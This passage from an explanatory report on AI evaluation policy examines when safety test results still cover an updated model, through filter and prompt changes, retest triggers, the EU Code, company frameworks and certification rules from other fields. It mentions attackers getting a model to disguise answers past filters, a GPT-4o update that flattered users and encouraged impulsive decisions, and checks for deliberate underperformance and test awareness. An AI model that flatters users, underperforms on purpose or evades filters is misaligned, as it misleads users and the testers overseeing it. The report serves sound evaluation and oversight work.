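| Further training | Bridging test | Retest in full | Retest in full |

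Adding a new output filter doesn't affect the first two results, because the tester measured both with filters off. But the jailbreak result no longer applies, and rerunning only the old attacks would make the filter look more effective than it is.

If the filter reads only finished text, the tester can run a quick check before anyone spends 30 hours on new attacks. The tester can send the filter harmful answers saved from earlier attacks, mixed with some harmless ones, and see which it blocks. If it lets many of the harmful answers through, it has already failed. If it blocks them all, it still needs testing against attackers who adapt to it, for instance by getting the model to disguise its answers.

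The effect of a rewritten system prompt is hard to predict by reading it, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude Code's answers. But the prompt is the easiest layer to test separately, because the tester can run the old and new prompts on the same weights on the same day.

To check the refusal rate, the tester sends all 100 requests under both prompts and compares the two results for each request. To check the jailbreak, it reruns the saved attacks. If the attacks work about equally well under both prompts, the 30-hour figure is probably still roughly right. If the new prompt stops them, the attacks may have depended on the old wording, and the tester needs new attempts to learn how easily attackers can adapt.

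Further training can change anything the model does, so the tester should ask how much there was and what it was for. A few days of training on tone probably doesn't change most hacking skills, and a bridging test can check this. SecureBio planned a rerun on the released GPT-5.5 for a similar reason. Refusals are easier to change by accident, and repeating 100 short requests takes little time, so there is no reason to shorten that test.

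After further training, the tester also needs a new reduced-refusal version. The old one was made from the earlier checkpoint, so a tester who reused it would be measuring the old model and might conclude that nothing had changed.

### What should trigger a retest

All of this depends on someone noticing a change and deciding it counts. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change".

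The capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation after a large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or when a new dangerous capability appears. The drift trigger requires updated documentation when answers to a fixed set of prompts shift, and the component trigger requires a log entry.

The capability trigger is hard to use in practice because nobody knows whether a benchmark score has changed until someone runs the benchmark. It therefore seems best to work from the least demanding check to the most demanding. The developer knows when it has changed a component, so the log entry can prompt a quick set of probes. If the probes show a shift, the tester runs a bridging test, and if that shows a large difference, a full evaluation. An access agreement should also add the weights to the list of components, because Abraham and Bucknall's list covers only the parts around the model. Without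 that addition, a new checkpoint would count only if someone had already measured its effects.

Sometimes no test exists for the problem a new version introduces. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

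A capability trigger would probably have missed this update, because the problem was the model's manner, not a new dangerous skill. A drift trigger could have caught it, but only if the prompts invited flattery, for example by asking for an opinion on a bad business plan. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch when the measurements looked good. Outside testers should likewise include some open-ended conversations in a bridging test, and report an experienced tester's unease even if no score supports it.

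### Rules on updates in the EU Code and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice has the strictest timetable for reassessing a changed model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use and serious incidents can all prompt an update. If a deliberate change is the cause, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting that change on the market.

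For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to things like tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

Under the "similarly safe or safer" rule, a model that qualifies also doesn't need an independent evaluation. To qualify, the model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any difference, including in the safeguards, that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A slightly retrained model could go on sale without any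 outside testing if the developer's own light tests showed no material increase in risk.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "best practice" but not "material", "minor" or "negligible". Abraham and Bucknall point out that the Commission has published an indicative threshold, based on computing power, for "substantial modification". The threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning, so it is little help in judging a new filter or system prompt.

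Developers could define what counts as material themselves. The Code requires each model report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. A developer could write, for example, that the justification lapses if refusals on a named test fall below 95%. Everyone would then know one thing that counts as material for that model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the Code and a Californian law, follows the Code closely but is looser in one place. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exemption omits "materially" and also requires that the model's tendencies and what it has access to have not changed. If a model became more deceptive but not more capable, the Code's exemption would not apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI also says it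 may "from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. An incremental update counts if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which OpenAI could hardly detect without testing. If a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (by training a smaller model to imitate it) ordinarily need no extra safety measures. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. These rules may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

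Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules a main risk report every three to six months rather than with every release, although each new model still gets a system card. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis if it decides that a new public model is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed. If it changes a safeguard described in a risk report, it generally discloses the change in the next report, possibly months later. It intends to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly" increase the risk, but the policy gives no measure of what is significant.

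All these rules let the developer judge first whether a change is material, so a tester who wants a firmer rule has to put it in the access agreement. Under the agreement, a change might count as material if it alters the weights or a filter, moves the score on an agreed bridging test by more than 5 points, or lets a previously blocked attack succeed. The 5-point threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but both sides would know in advance when a retest was due.

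### How other fields handle patches

Other industries have long had to decide whether a certificate still holds after a patch. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls, and each certificate covers a specific version of a product. Under the scheme's assurance continuity rules, a manufacturer that changes the product writes an impact analysis report describing the changes since the certified version and their effect on the security claims.

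The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. If they are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where it can. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. Extending a certificate gives no assurance that the product resists attack methods discovered since the original evaluation. Checking resistance to those methods requires a separate reassessment.

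FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. The United States and Canada jointly run its validation programme, and under the programme's management manual, the amount of retesting depends on the change. If a change does not affect security, an accredited laboratory confirms this and the module needs little or no retesting. If it affects less than about 30% of the module's security-relevant features, the laboratory tests the affected requirements and runs regression tests to check that the rest still works. Larger changes need full validation.

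The programme also has a quicker route for fixing published vulnerabilities, but a patched module isn't validated until the programme has processed it. Until then, an organisation that must use validated modules may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. According to the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include acceptance criteria for each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a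 new application.

Developers of AI models could easily adopt the impact analysis report, since they already know what they changed, and testers could check the report against the change log. The FDA's approach would suit filters particularly well. For example, a developer and a tester could agree that the developer may retrain its output filter without a new round of attacks if the new filter blocks at least 98% of a secret set of harmful answers, blocks no more than 2% of harmless ones, and stops every attack reported so far. The tester would keep the secret set and run the check, and the developer could fix a jailbreak and have the fix checked the same day. The plan should still require new attacks every few months, because a fixed set of answers doesn't test the filter against new techniques.

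The distinction between small and large changes is harder to apply to AI. An engineer who changes one function in a cryptographic module can usually work out which other functions depend on it, but further training can alter billions of a model's weights, and nobody can trace the effects in that way. A figure such as 30% therefore has no obvious meaning for a model. Even an update that its developer expects to be subtle can have large effects, as one to GPT-4o did.

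The FDA's plans also assume a fixed intended use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan, but people use general-purpose models for almost anything. Perhaps the biggest difference is that the other schemes have an independent body that can refuse to certify a product. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but no public body routinely certifies that a new version of a general-purpose model has passed its tests.

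### Stating which version the results cover

Readers can't apply any of these rules unless they know which version the testers used. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

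Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters. Both versions were called Maverick, so a reader could easily credit the downloadable model with the experimental version's score. Under the procedure described here, Meta would have needed a full retest, because it had trained the experimental version to do well at what the leaderboard measures.

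Developers and testers often describe a version with a short phrase, and the common ones support quite different conclusions.

| Phrase | Example | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | METR's test of GPT-4.5 | The model had this ability or fault at one point in its training | Whether the released model still has it |
| Representative launch checkpoint | UK AISI's and CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 | The developer considers the tested model close to the released one | How close it is, and on which tasks |
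| Final checkpoint | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The weights are the released ones, if the description is accurate | Whether the prompt, filters, routing and settings also match |

Results from an earlier checkpoint are most useful as a warning. If the checkpoint could do something dangerous, the developer should have to show that the released model can't. A checkpoint's failure at a dangerous task is much weaker evidence about the released model, which has had more training.

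A developer's claim that the tested version is "representative" of the released one is a judgement, and readers should look for the evidence behind it. The developer could support it by publishing both versions' scores on the same tasks. Without such evidence, readers know only that the developer doesn't expect the differences to matter.

"Final checkpoint" is the most informative of the three phrases, but it covers only the weights, and testing a final checkpoint doesn't guarantee a clear result. METR had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. A reader who saw only "final checkpoint" might think METR based this conclusion on its own measurements.

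Two documents from 2026 list what else a report should contain. In its May playbook, OpenAI asks for six kinds of detail, mainly for tests of agents. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance on automated tests, including what testers should record and report.

| Subject | OpenAI | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The test's purpose and a precise definition of what it measures |
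| Tasks | Enough detail to show which skills or failures the test covers | What each benchmark measures, and the version of the evaluation code |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, provider, known serving details, and whether safeguards were on |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Number of trials and reasoning effort |
| Getting the best performance | Harness choices, and how closely the test reflects the claim | Prompts and settings tried, and the reasons for the final choice |
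| Checks on the result | Cheating, refusals, leaked answers, deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested | Statistical uncertainty, awareness of being tested, and full logs of the runs and scoring |

Neither list explicitly asks for a comparison between the tested and released versions. OpenAI comes closest by asking how well the test reflects the broader claim, while the network leaves the interpretation of results outside its guidance. A report therefore needs a separate version statement. Here is an invented one:

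> The institute tested Model X, snapshot x-0504, from 4 to 15 May 2026, with system prompt P3, output filter F2, web search and high reasoning effort. Capability tests used a reduced-refusal version of that snapshot with filters off. The developer replaced filter F1 with F2 on 6 May, and the institute repeated all earlier safeguard tests. The product released on 28 May uses further-trained weights, x-0526. A 40-task bridging test found no large change in hacking ability. Nobody outside the company has retested the released product's safeguards.

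The statement should almost always be safe to publish because it contains no dangerous datasets or details of jailbreaks. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI safety institute argues that testers should withhold these but otherwise share as much as possible. If the developer doesn't want to reveal its internal names, arbitrary identifiers would work just as well.

The names must be snapshot identifiers, because an alias may later point to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek documented ten releases in nineteen months under one name, deepseek-chat. They check whether a published evaluation can be linked to a model on sale by asking whether the evaluation names a unique version, whether that version is still available through the API, and whether the method is detailed enough to repeat. The invented statement by itself meets only the first condition. To meet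 the other two, the developer would have to keep x-0504 available, and the rest of the report would have to describe the tests.
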